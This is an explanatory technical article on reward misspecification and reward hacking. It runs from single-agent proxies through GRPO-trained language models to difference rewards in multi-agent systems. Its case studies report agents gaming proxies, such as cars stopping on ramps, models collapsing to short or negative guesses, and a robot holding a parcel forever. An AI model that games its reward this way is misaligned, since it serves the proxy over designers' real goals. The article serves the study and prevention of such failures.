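Designers often add a reward for a useful step on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with three states to show that even a small reward of this kind can ruin the result. In a warehouse version of the example, a robot receives 0 for each step it waits for an order, −1 for each step it holds the parcel and 100 for each delivery. While it waits, an order arrives with a chance of 1 in 100 per step. The robot can then deliver the parcel at the next step or keep holding it, and after a delivery it goes back to waiting.

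Always delivering earns an average true reward of about 0.97 per step, because the robot spends nearly all its time waiting. If the proxy gives 5 for holding a parcel instead of −1, delivering as before earns about 1.03 per step, but holding one parcel for ever earns 5. The robot therefore never delivers again, and its true average falls to −1, the worst possible. This happens whenever the reward for holding is above 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the reward for delivery.

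This happens when the state with the high reward is hard to revisit, while the state that leads to it is easy to stay in and earns little or nothing. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, leads to the worst outcome if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. They choose the environment after fixing the size of the error, so the theorem doesn't show that slight errors are ruinous in every environment. They do cite an agent with a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which climbed to the top of a ladder on its way to a key and stayed there.

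A learned reward can contain the same confusion even when nobody has added a shaping reward. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour may choose the one that seems more likely to lead to a good outcome, and standard reward learning then treats the promise of future reward as reward already received. When designers write the bonus by hand, they can avoid this problem with potential-based shaping, which rewards progress, so a robot that stands still earns no bonus.

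### Staying close to familiar behaviour

If almost every proxy is hackable, a weaker guarantee may be more useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the hackability test to only two policies, the one that optimises the repaired reward and a reference policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking by a similar comparison with a base policy, which is some ordinary way of doing the task. They count a reward as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy.

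Their traffic example shows why this fits how designers work. A few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the true reward is short journeys for everyone. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, in ordinary driving, faster traffic means shorter journeys. But when the automated cars are trained to maximise average speed, they block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway speeds up while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely, so higher average speed no longer goes with shorter journeys.

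This definition is more lenient than the one used so far. If the base policy picks each of the four warehouse policies equally often, it is worth 7 to the designer, the same as always driving flat-out. Driving flat-out therefore doesn't count as hacking, even though training passed through a policy worth 7.45 and brisk would have given 8.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain over the base policy:

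true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy. The χ² term measures how far the new occupancy measure has moved from the base one, and it grows quickly when the agent does things the base policy rarely did. In the warehouse, r is 0.70. At the first turn of the path, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.26 in the original units, and the actual gain is 0.45. For the always-flat-out policy, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.10, so it can no longer rule out harm.

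The formula suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for leaving the base policy's occupancy measure. Language-model training already uses a penalty, but on differences between action probabilities, measured by KL divergence. Over many steps small differences in action add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the base policy and led to very different blood glucose. The median true returns, with the best penalty strength for each method, were as follows (higher is better, and traffic and glucose are in thousands):

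| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The occupancy penalty prevented hacking in all three environments. In the traffic and glucose environments, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, where the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits their political cost, it achieved only 11%. A penalty keeps the agent away from unfamiliar behaviour but gives it no information about a term missing from the proxy.

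Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out another weakness of the method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the true return, which a designer doesn't have. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. One variant covers misweighting, where the reward terms are known and only their weights are uncertain.

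A simplified version works in the warehouse. If the designer knows only that the throughput weight should lie between 0.4 and 0.7, the lowest possible scores are 6.9 for careful, 8 for brisk, 4.6 for reckless and 5.6 for flat-out. Brisk is the robust choice because its lowest score is the highest, and the designer can choose it without inferring the true weight. Caution can lower the score here too, because flat-out would have scored 9.8 if the right weight had been 0.7.

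In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, both variants had better worst-case returns than the occupancy penalty. The variant with known terms did best when the worst case ranged only over weights on those terms, but did less well when the evaluation used terms it had not trained on. This variant also reports the worst-case weights, from which a designer can see where the policy is most exposed. The designer must still supply r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge there is no principled way to choose it.

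### When other agents adapt

These results assume a single agent in an environment with fixed dynamics. They also apply to a fleet of robots if one controller chooses every robot's action and trains on a team reward, because the fleet is then a single agent with a very large set of actions. Several assumptions fail when the robots learn separately.

Robot A's environment now includes B, so the set of occupancy measures A can reach changes shape as B learns. The angle between A's proxy and the true reward depends on that set, so it can widen even if neither reward changes. A limit θ on this angle that was large enough early in training may be too small later, in which case the stopping rule's guarantee no longer holds.

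Return also stops being linear in the way the geometric argument needs when the robots randomise independently. In the aisle, two arrangements are each worth 1 to the warehouse: A goes while B waits, or B goes while A waits. A controller that chooses between them with a single coin toss still gets 1. If each robot tosses its own coin, they collide a quarter of the time (worth −0.6) and both wait a quarter of the time (worth 0), so the average falls to 0.35. The mixtures in the hackability argument and the straight paths in the geometric one both require the shared coin.

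A penalty for leaving the base policy also gives less protection, because robot A can keep its own policy unchanged and still end up in unfamiliar states when robot B changes its behaviour. The correlation r came from data in which both robots behaved as usual, so the penalty would have to apply to the occupancy measure of the joint policy, which neither robot controls alone.

A single agent with a perfect reward gets closer to the intended objective as it optimises better. The largest difference with several agents is that they at best reach an equilibrium, which can be bad even when the reward is accurate. This happens in the aisle example with the correct collision weight of −0.3.

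## What do experiments show when the weights are wrong?

Two controlled studies gave agents rewards with wrong or risky weights and measured how well the agents achieved the real goal. Each study trained a single policy, so neither shows what happens when agents learn separately. One simulated traffic with many cars, but the same policy controlled all the cars that learned.

### Nine flawed proxies

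In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four environments: motorway traffic, a pandemic in which the agent sets social-distancing rules, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a simulated patient with diabetes. They wrote a true reward for each environment and nine flawed proxies in total. They then varied the agents' capability by changing model size, training time, action resolution and observation noise.

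They sort the flaws into misweightings, such as too small a penalty on acceleration; ontological errors, such as using average speed to represent short journey times; and scope errors, such as measuring speed only near a junction.

Their best-known example uses the average-speed proxy. A learned policy controls a car joining a motorway, and a model of human driving controls the traffic already on it. Small networks let the car merge, which briefly slows everyone else. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp, so the average speed rises but the car never arrives. The same behaviour appears in the traffic example of Laidlaw and colleagues.

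Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward as agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply. Driving at full speed caused one such drop in the warehouse fleet. Because the behaviour of weaker agents shows no sign of these changes, Pan and colleagues also propose detectors for anomalous policies.

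Four of the nine proxies were misweightings, and the paper's main table lists only one of them as harmful, the one with too small a penalty on lane changes. The other three had too small a penalty on acceleration, on harm to health in the pandemic and on movement in Riverraid, and they did no damage. Four of the five proxies that were not misweightings were harmful.

Misweighting may therefore be a milder kind of error, but nine proxies are too few to establish this. Even if harm were unrelated to the kind of error, at most one of the five harmful proxies would fall among the four misweightings about one time in six. The categories also overlap. Pan and colleagues count a pandemic proxy that ignores political cost as ontological, although it could also count as giving political cost a weight of zero.

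Other results in the same paper make misweighting look worse. In Riverraid, longer training on the misweighted reward raised the proxy and lowered the true reward, although the main table lists this proxy as harmless. For their detection tests, Pan and colleagues also labelled individual policies as acceptable or problematic, and they labelled 7 of the 10 misweighted policies in the merging environment problematic. The table summarises a trend across agents, so it can miss both a fall in true reward during training and a set of policies that are bad at every size. It also gives only a yes or no for each proxy, not how far off a weight can be before it does harm.

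### Why correlation did not protect the goal

Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking can occur even when the proxy correlates positively with the true reward. They measured the correlation over repeated runs of the same policy, once early in training and once at the end. It was usually lower at the end but still clearly positive.

This is possible because a correlation within one policy doesn't show what happens when the policy changes. Suppose three runs of a weak policy score 50, 52 and 54 on the proxy and 60, 62 and 64 on the true reward. Three runs of a stronger policy score 70, 72 and 74 on the proxy but 30, 32 and 34 on the true reward. The correlation is perfect within each policy, yet switching to the stronger one lowers the mean true reward from 62 to 32.

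Learned rewards have the same weakness. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model and used a larger reward model as the true reward. The two rewards were correlated on answers from the base policy, but unrestricted training on the small model's scores lowered the median true score from 16.4 to 9.2. Liu and colleagues note that a correlation measured under a reference policy does not limit how low the true reward can be in states that policy never visits.

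### When the easier reward wins

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study language models trained on two rewards at once. The primary reward is for a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward is for some other property, such as brevity. Even when each reward accurately measures something the designer wants, training can fail because of how the designer combines them.

In their theoretical model, the policy decides once whether to go for the bonus, go for a correct answer, or do neither. Going for the bonus always earns it, and the answer is also correct with probability η. Going for a correct answer earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it succeeds with probability ρ, and then earns only the primary reward.

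If each reward is worth 1, a policy that goes for the bonus earns 1 + η on average, and one that goes for a correct answer earns 2η + (1 − η)ρ. The bonus policy therefore earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more, which is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the correctness policy is right 91% of the time and earns 1.01, while the bonus policy is right 10% of the time and earns 1.10. If correctness should have a weight of 0.9 and the bonus 0.1, the correctness policy is worth 0.83 and the bonus policy 0.19.

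Li and colleagues prove that training converges to the bonus from any starting point, for every rule that treats the two rewards symmetrically and gives credit for either one alone. The proof covers the average behaviour of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation.

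They tested this on mathematics problems with two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. One bonus went to answers shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments). The other went to negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have one, and so imitated a flaw in a grader. The table gives pass@4, the share of unseen problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct:

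| | Brief, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Gated bonus | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With equal weights, the brevity bonus produced bare guesses about nine tokens long, and the other bonus almost always produced negative answers. Programming tasks gave similar results. When a program earned a bonus for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, the smaller model's pass@4 fell to zero.

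Such a failure is easy to miss if the designer compares the trained model only with the untrained one. The larger model's guesses score 0.220, almost three times its score before training. The untrained model averaged 497 tokens per answer with a limit of 512, so it probably often ran out of space. The failure becomes obvious only in comparison with the 0.634 from training on correctness alone. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count it as reward hacking, because the definition requires a fall below the base policy.

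### Lowering the weight

Giving the bonus less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model with the negative-answer bonus, and every run ended with almost only negative answers. Accuracy on single attempts ended at 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 when the reward was for correctness alone.

A weight of 0.1 worked on the larger model with the same bonus but failed with the brevity bonus. Short guesses were right about a fifth of the time, earning both rewards, which may partly explain the difference. The successful run may also have ended too early to show a collapse. In another experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with equal weights and the negative-answer bonus matched the correctness-only model for most of its training, but then its accuracy fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for the correctness-only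 model.

With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, training the larger model ended at a policy with a lower weighted reward than the policy trained on correctness alone. In the paper's figures, the collapsed policy was correct on 20% of attempts and brief on all of them, which gives a reward of about 0.28. The policy trained on correctness alone was correct on 50% and brief on 20%, and would have received about 0.47. The weights therefore ranked the two policies correctly, so the collapse doesn't show that 0.1 was too much weight on brevity. With equal weights, the collapsed policy does receive more reward, 0.60 against 0.35, so that failure is a true misweighting.

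The likely cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and only one is short and earns a bonus. After rescaling, the short answer gets a score of √7, about 2.65, whether the bonus was worth 0.1 or 0.001. On such problems, training therefore pushes just as strongly towards short answers however small the bonus's weight is.

Li and colleagues calculated how large the bonus weight can be, relative to the weight on correctness, before their simple model switches to the bonus. Here no answer can earn both rewards:

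| Chance of success ρ | Without rescaling | GRPO, starting mostly at correctness | GRPO, starting mostly at the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

Rescaling helps on easy problems but hurts on hard ones. When ρ is 0.2, GRPO selects the bonus at every ratio tested, down to 0.001, even if the policy initially attempts a correct answer 85% of the time. Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so no single positive weight is safe for all of them.

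Without the division, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would be safe in this model wherever ρ exceeds 0.11. Li and colleagues trained real models with a variant that omits the division, but only with equal weights, where the theory predicts collapse even without the division, and the models mostly collapsed. A run of that variant at 0.9 and 0.1 would show how much of the failure comes from the weights and how much from the algorithm.

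A weight that suits the objective can thus still be wrong for the algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* supports this with experiments in which reward functions were overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, and with evidence of the same overfitting when experts designed rewards by hand. Designers who keep adjusting a weight until the agent behaves well may be compensating for the optimiser.

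### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

Instead of shrinking the bonus, Li and colleagues make it depend on correctness. With P for the primary reward and A for the auxiliary one, both 0 or 1, the gated reward is

r = P(1 + λA) / (1 + λ).

At λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. In the two-reward model, training now converges to correctness from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as success is possible.

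Multiplying out the formula gives a weighted sum of P and the product PA, with no weight on A alone. Gating therefore changes the terms of the reward as well as the weights. The designer wanted correct answers to be brief but rewarded brevity in general, a mistake closer to an ontological error than to misweighting.

The full method, trust-anchored gating, also chooses which reward to use as the gate. It briefly trains a separate copy of the model on each reward and picks the reward that changed the model's original behaviour least. The reasoning is that exploiting a loophole usually requires answers the original model almost never gave. This method picked correctness in every experiment. But a small change in behaviour doesn't prove that a reward matches the intended objective, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and the method assumes that one reward deserves priority over all the others.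 In a warehouse where both deliveries and injuries matter, it would be hard to say which reward that is.

Gating worked far better than either set of fixed weights with the brevity bonus, and shortened the larger model's answers by 44% compared with training on correctness alone. But it also lowered accuracy, from a pass@4 of 0.634 to 0.581. On the smaller model, 39% of attempts were short and wrong, compared with about 7% when training on correctness alone, even though these attempts earned no reward. The extra reward for short correct answers apparently taught the model to answer briefly even on problems it could solve only at length. Accuracy was below that of the correctness-only model for all values of λ tested, from 0.25 to 4.

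A gate also does nothing once every answer in a group is correct. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, show that rescaling each reward separately can then turn a trivial difference in length into a large penalty. If eight answers are all correct and one has a length score 0.01 below the rest, that answer scores −2.47 after rescaling. By comparison, a wrong answer scores −1.87 in a group with four wrong answers and four correct ones of equal length score.

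Leng and colleagues trained models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing together, with gated bonuses for length and, in writing, for a reward model's score. Removing the bonuses raised one model's mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered its writing score by 5.3. Halving their weight instead raised the mathematics score much less. Their method adjusts the rescaled bonus scores so that they never favour a less correct answer. In its default form, it gives all answers with full marks the same bonus score. It beat ordinary gated training by more than four points on average for all three models tested.

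Partial credit also weakens a gate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on training language models, describes a search agent that received bonuses for wrong answers until a gate stopped this. The gate multiplies the bonuses by F · sigmoid(F), where F is a correctness score from 0 to 1 and the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.73 over that range. A completely wrong answer gets no bonus. But if the bonuses add up to 1 before gating, an answer with F = 0.5 gets 0.81 in total and beats an answer with F = 0.6 and no bonus, so the gate fully protects correctness only when F can only be 0 or 1.

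### When a wrong weight is harmless

A wrong weight does no harm if training still settles on the same behaviour. This seems true of three of the four misweightings in Pan and colleagues' main table. A plausible reason is that an agent can't earn much by exploiting a low penalty on acceleration alone, since it still has to keep the traffic moving. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model can earn the whole bonus without attempting the main task. This makes a small error in a weight more dangerous, and with GRPO even a correct weight may fail if the main task is hard enough.

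The effect of capability also differs between the studies. Larger networks did more harm in the merging example, but only the larger Qwen model withstood the negative-answer bonus at a weight of 0.1. Small networks didn't find the strategy of stopping a car on a ramp, whereas a model of any size can put a minus sign in front of a number. Greater capability may have helped mainly with the exploit in the traffic simulator and with the real task in mathematics.

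The collapses in Li and colleagues' experiments are unusually easy to see. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like total failure and more often produces answers that seem good to the evaluator. Li and colleagues chose artificial bonuses with an obvious shortcut, which makes the mechanism clear but probably overstates how completely an ordinary bonus would dominate what agents learn. A warehouse robot with a bonus for smooth driving might still deliver parcels but avoid the awkward shelves, and its designer would find that much harder to notice.

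## When does an agent's own reward agree with the group's objective?

A designer who knows exactly what a group should achieve still has to give each separate learner its own reward. In the aisle with a correct collision weight of −0.3, both robots go, and the warehouse total is 0.4, compared with 1 when only one goes. Suppose A's reward is instead the warehouse total minus what the total would have been if A had waited. If B is already going, A gets 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 for going too and 0 for waiting, so it waits. A would still wait under any other negative collision weight, whereas the exact weight decided the outcome when each robot trained on its own payoff.

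### Factored rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed a theory of such rewards from the late 1990s. Let z be the joint action of all the agents, G(z) the group objective and g_i(z) the reward of agent i. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if, for every agent i and any two joint actions z and z′ that differ only in what i does,

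g_i(z) ≥ g_i(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′).

When rewards are factored, an agent that raises its own reward cannot lower G, provided the other agents behave as before. It may still lower the other agents' rewards. A team reward is factored because every g_i is G itself.

A weaker condition, that any change which raises every agent's reward also raises G, is not enough. Rewards that add up to G always meet it, but Wolpert and Tumer (1999) reject it in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, using the example of rush-hour traffic. If G is the sum of how well each driver does, anything that speeds up every driver raises G, yet drivers who each pursue their own fastest route still produce a jam. This happens because each driver chooses only their own route, not the outcome for everybody.

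In a small example, ten agents each decide whether to attend an event. With k attending, the group value is k up to k = 6 and 12 − k above that, because of crowding. Those who attend share the value equally, and those who stay away get nothing. An attendee's share is always above zero, so all ten attend, and the group value is 2, or 0.2 each. If six attended at a time in rotation, each agent would average 0.6, but no single agent gains by staying home.

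### The difference reward

The difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened had the agent taken a fixed default action c_i:

D_i = G(z) − G(z with i's action replaced by c_i).

To see that it is factored, take two joint actions z and z′ that differ only in agent i's action. Replacing that action with c_i turns both into the same joint action, so the subtracted terms are equal and cancel:

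D_i(z) − D_i(z′) = G(z) − G(z′).

When an agent changes its own behaviour, its reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the group's objective. The argument requires only that agent i cannot influence the subtracted term, so subtracting any other term that depends only on the other agents would also work. Wolpert and Tumer prove more generally that a reward is factored if and only if it can be written as a function that increases with G and otherwise depends only on the other agents' behaviour.

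In the attendance example, let the default be staying home. An agent that stays home gets 0. One that attends gets the change in value that its presence causes:

| Attendance | Group value | Equal share | Difference reward for attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.71 | −1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | −1 |

If ten agents attend at the start, each gets −1 and would rather leave. They leave one at a time until six remain. Any agent, attending or absent, would then lose 1 by switching, so nobody moves and the value is 6, the highest possible.

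This result depends on the agents changing their choices one after another. If all ten reacted to the −1 at once, they would all go home and the value would be 0. The definition of factored covers a change by one agent while the others keep their choices fixed, which isn't the case when agents learn at the same time. There is also an equilibrium in which each agent attends at random with a probability of about 61%. No agent can do better by changing alone, but attendance varies from one event to the next and the average value is only about 4.8.

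### Learnability

Even if a team reward is already factored, subtracting a term from it can make credit assignment easier, which matters more as the group grows and credit becomes harder to assign. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare this problem with stock options, which usually motivate staff better in a small company than in a large one, where employees can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

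Learnability is the size of the change in an agent's reward when its own behaviour varies, divided by the size of the change when the other agents' behaviour varies. A reward that depends only on the agent's own action has infinite learnability.

A perfectly learnable reward, which depends only on the agent's own action, usually can't also be factored. Suppose two agents choose numbers x and y, and G = xy. A perfectly learnable reward for the first agent depends on x alone. But raising x helps the group when y is positive and hurts it when y is negative, so a reward that ignores y is wrong in one of the two cases. The difference reward is a compromise that keeps the dependence on other agents needed for alignment and removes much of the rest. Wolpert and Tumer advise giving more weight to factoredness as a system nears an equilibrium, so that it doesn't settle at the wrong point.

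Wolpert and colleagues tested three rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur devised. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors (about 2.2) and has fallen to 0.44 by 24. G is the sum over the seven nights. Every agent uses the same simple learning rule, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each night and favours the best. A typical result after 2,000 weeks looked like this:

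| Reward | Attendance | Average value | Weeks to reach the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | About equal every night | 3.25 | Never |
| Team reward | In between | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| Difference reward | 6 on six nights, 132 on the other | 13.05 | Fewer than 220 |

The highest possible value of the group's objective is about 13.24. With equal shares, an agent's reward is e^(−x/6), where x is the number of visitors on its night. A less crowded night therefore always gives a higher reward, and the agents spread out until every night is equally overcrowded. Under the difference reward, that even spread is unstable. An agent on a night with 24 visitors gets −0.058, but it would get −0.052 by moving to another such night as the 25th visitor, because one more person does less harm where it is already very crowded. The agents therefore crowd onto one night and leave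 the other six at their best size.

The team reward also reached the best outcome, but took more than thirty times as long. Wolpert and colleagues calculate that the difference reward is about eleven times as learnable in this problem. It is also easier to compute, since an agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night. When only one night of the week had value, the gap in speed shrank to a factor of five, so the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the problem.

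### Choosing the default

Wolpert and Tumer call the difference reward with a fixed default the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like had he never lived. The default doesn't have to represent the agent's absence. Every default gives a factored reward, but some make learning much easier.

The aristocrat utility subtracts an average over the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely each was. In the attendance example, if an agent is equally likely to attend or stay home, its reward is half the difference reward for attending when it attends, and the negative of that amount when it stays home. The gap between the two actions is the same as under the difference reward, but the average variance is half as large because the noise is spread over both actions. Under fairly mild approximations, no other subtracted term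 gives a more learnable reward. However, the average depends on the agent's own action probabilities, which change once it starts to learn from the new reward. Designers can avoid this circularity by using a fixed default close to the agent's average action, such as one third of each of three moves, even if no agent could actually take it. Wolpert and Tumer report that this almost always gives better group results than removing the agent.

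Tumer and Wolpert compared these rewards in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. In their task, each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device, and the group's objective is for the errors of the included devices to cancel out. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility did up to twenty times better than a simple search that keeps any improvement it finds by chance. The wonderful life utility did not share that advantage, because only the aristocrat utility improved faster than random choice as the number of devices grew.

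The fixed default did better in a bin-packing task, where each agent places one of 20 items and the group tries to use as few bins as possible. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari found that 64% of runs with the wonderful life utility finished within one bin of the best result, as did 72% of runs that combined it with simulated annealing, a standard search method. No run with a team reward came that close. In another of the paper's tasks, where agents choose music formats, a default of choosing every format did better than a default of choosing none.

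The default is harder to apply when A's choice changes what B does later, because it has to replace everything that A's choice affected. Otherwise the subtracted term still depends on A, and the proof above fails. Wolpert and Tumer construct a case with leaders, each of whom has two followers that always go to the bar on the leader's night. In a simplified version with one leader and two nights, the group is worth 1 on night 1 and 0 on night 0, and night 0 is the default. If the designer replaces the nights of all three agents, the leader correctly gets 1 − 0 = 1 for choosing night 1. If the designer replaces only the leader's night, the subtracted term is the value of a group split across two nights. That split never happens, so nobody may have noticed what value the formula for G gives it. If the value is 3, the leader gets 1 − 3 = −2 for choosing night 1, which is the right night, and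 0 for choosing night 0.

This example is deliberately difficult, and rough guesses can be good enough. In simulations of network traffic, routers that used a difference reward based on guessed effects achieved better total throughput than routers that each knew the true shortest path. The designer also needs a way to calculate G for an event that didn't occur. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) does this directly from the reward function when it is known, and trains a neural network to estimate the reward function when it isn't. An estimated reward function is another proxy and has its own errors.

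### Stable but not best

A factored reward prevents an agent from gaining by making the group worse off, but it does not guarantee the best outcome. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the group gets 10 for (A,A), 6 for (B,B) and 0 if they differ. Both receive the group's payoff as a team reward. At (B,B), an agent that switches alone lowers the payoff from 6 to 0, so neither switches, although both would get more at (A,A).

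A difference reward doesn't help. With A as the default action, an agent at (B,B) gets 6 − 0 = 6 and would get 0 by switching to A. More generally, under any factored reward, an agent gains by switching actions exactly when the switch raises G, so all factored rewards for the same G have the same pure-strategy equilibria. Wolpert and Tumer describe these equilibria as local maxima of G, meaning that no agent can raise G by changing only its own action.

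The agents' starting behaviour largely decides which equilibrium they reach. If the other agent chooses A with probability q, choosing A gives an average reward of 10q and choosing B gives 6(1 − q), so A is better only when q is above 0.375. Two agents that start by choosing at random should therefore drift towards (A,A), while two that start by usually choosing B will probably continue to choose it. In both cases the weights in G and each agent's share of G are correct, so the remaining problem is equilibrium selection.

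### Shaping without changing the game

Potential-based shaping can influence this selection without changing the equilibria themselves. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising each state s looks, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor the agent already uses. Over an episode with discounting, these extra rewards add up to

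γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0) + γ(γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The potentials of all states between the first and last cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which the agent's actions don't affect. Such shaping therefore leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended this to several agents. If the policies of all agents but one are fixed, shaping changes the return of each of that agent's policies by the same constant, so a switch that didn't increase its return before still doesn't. This is true for every agent, so the set of equilibria is unchanged, even if each agent has a different potential or only some have one.

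However, shaping can change which equilibrium training reaches. Devlin and Kudenko prove that shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ instead of zero. Under the usual conditions, a single agent eventually learns the best policy from any starting estimates, but several agents may reach a different equilibrium because what one tries early changes what the others experience.

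They tested this in a game with two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe path, worth 9, and a risky one. On the risky path both agents then pick a or b, and get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe path is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either letter. They ran each version 100 times:

- Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72% of the time.
- With a potential that favoured matching, they learned to match 100% of the time.
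- With a potential that favoured a mismatch, they never learned to match and settled on the safe path.
- With ordinary bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering certain states, the largest for a mismatch, they learned to mismatch.

The bad potential made the result worse, but it couldn't make a mismatch worth choosing. On the way to a mismatch, the agents collected two shaping rewards of 5, then lost 15 when the episode ended and the potential returned to zero. Their shaping rewards totaled −5, the same as on the safe path. The ordinary bonus of 30 was never taken back, so a mismatch earned −10 + 30 = 20 at the last step and became an equilibrium.

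The same problem arose with a single agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the designers gave the agent a bonus for each moment the bicycle stayed upright, and the agent rode in circles.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that among bonuses that depend only on the states before and after a step, only potential-based ones have this guarantee. Any other such bonus adds some amount Δ more for a detour than for the direct route between the same two states. They build a game in which the direct route gives Δ/2 more of the original reward, so the agent should take it, but adding the bonus makes the detour's total reward Δ/2 higher.

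That proof shows that every such bonus distorts some game, but the designer's game may not be one of them. Suppose each agent in the attendance example receives its difference reward plus a bonus b if it attends. The agents then behave as if the group objective were G + bk. At b = 0.5, six still attend. At b = 1.5, the bonus exceeds the crowding penalty of 1, so all ten attend and the true value is 2. An ordinary bonus can thus be harmless up to some threshold, but the designer has to know the threshold. An individual term is legitimate if each agent's attendance gives the group a benefit b that G left out, because adding b to each attendee's reward then makes the rewards factored for the corrected objective.

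A weight on a potential-based term is much safer. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for cooperating robots, turns estimates of each agent's contribution into a potential Φ and multiplies the resulting shaping reward F by a weight ρ that the designer sets. Since ρF is also potential-based, with potential ρΦ, no fixed value of ρ can add or remove an equilibrium. A poor value can still slow learning or lead the agents to a worse equilibrium.

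*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that the guarantee requires each agent's potential to depend on the state and not on the other agents' actions. By contrast, a term that rewards one agent when another does well changes the game. The potential may change during training, as the contribution estimates in *MARS-RA* do, if the value used when the agent enters a state is used again when it leaves. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs that learn from stored experience can recompute both potentials in each stored step with the current potential function, but the rewards they learn from then keep shifting.

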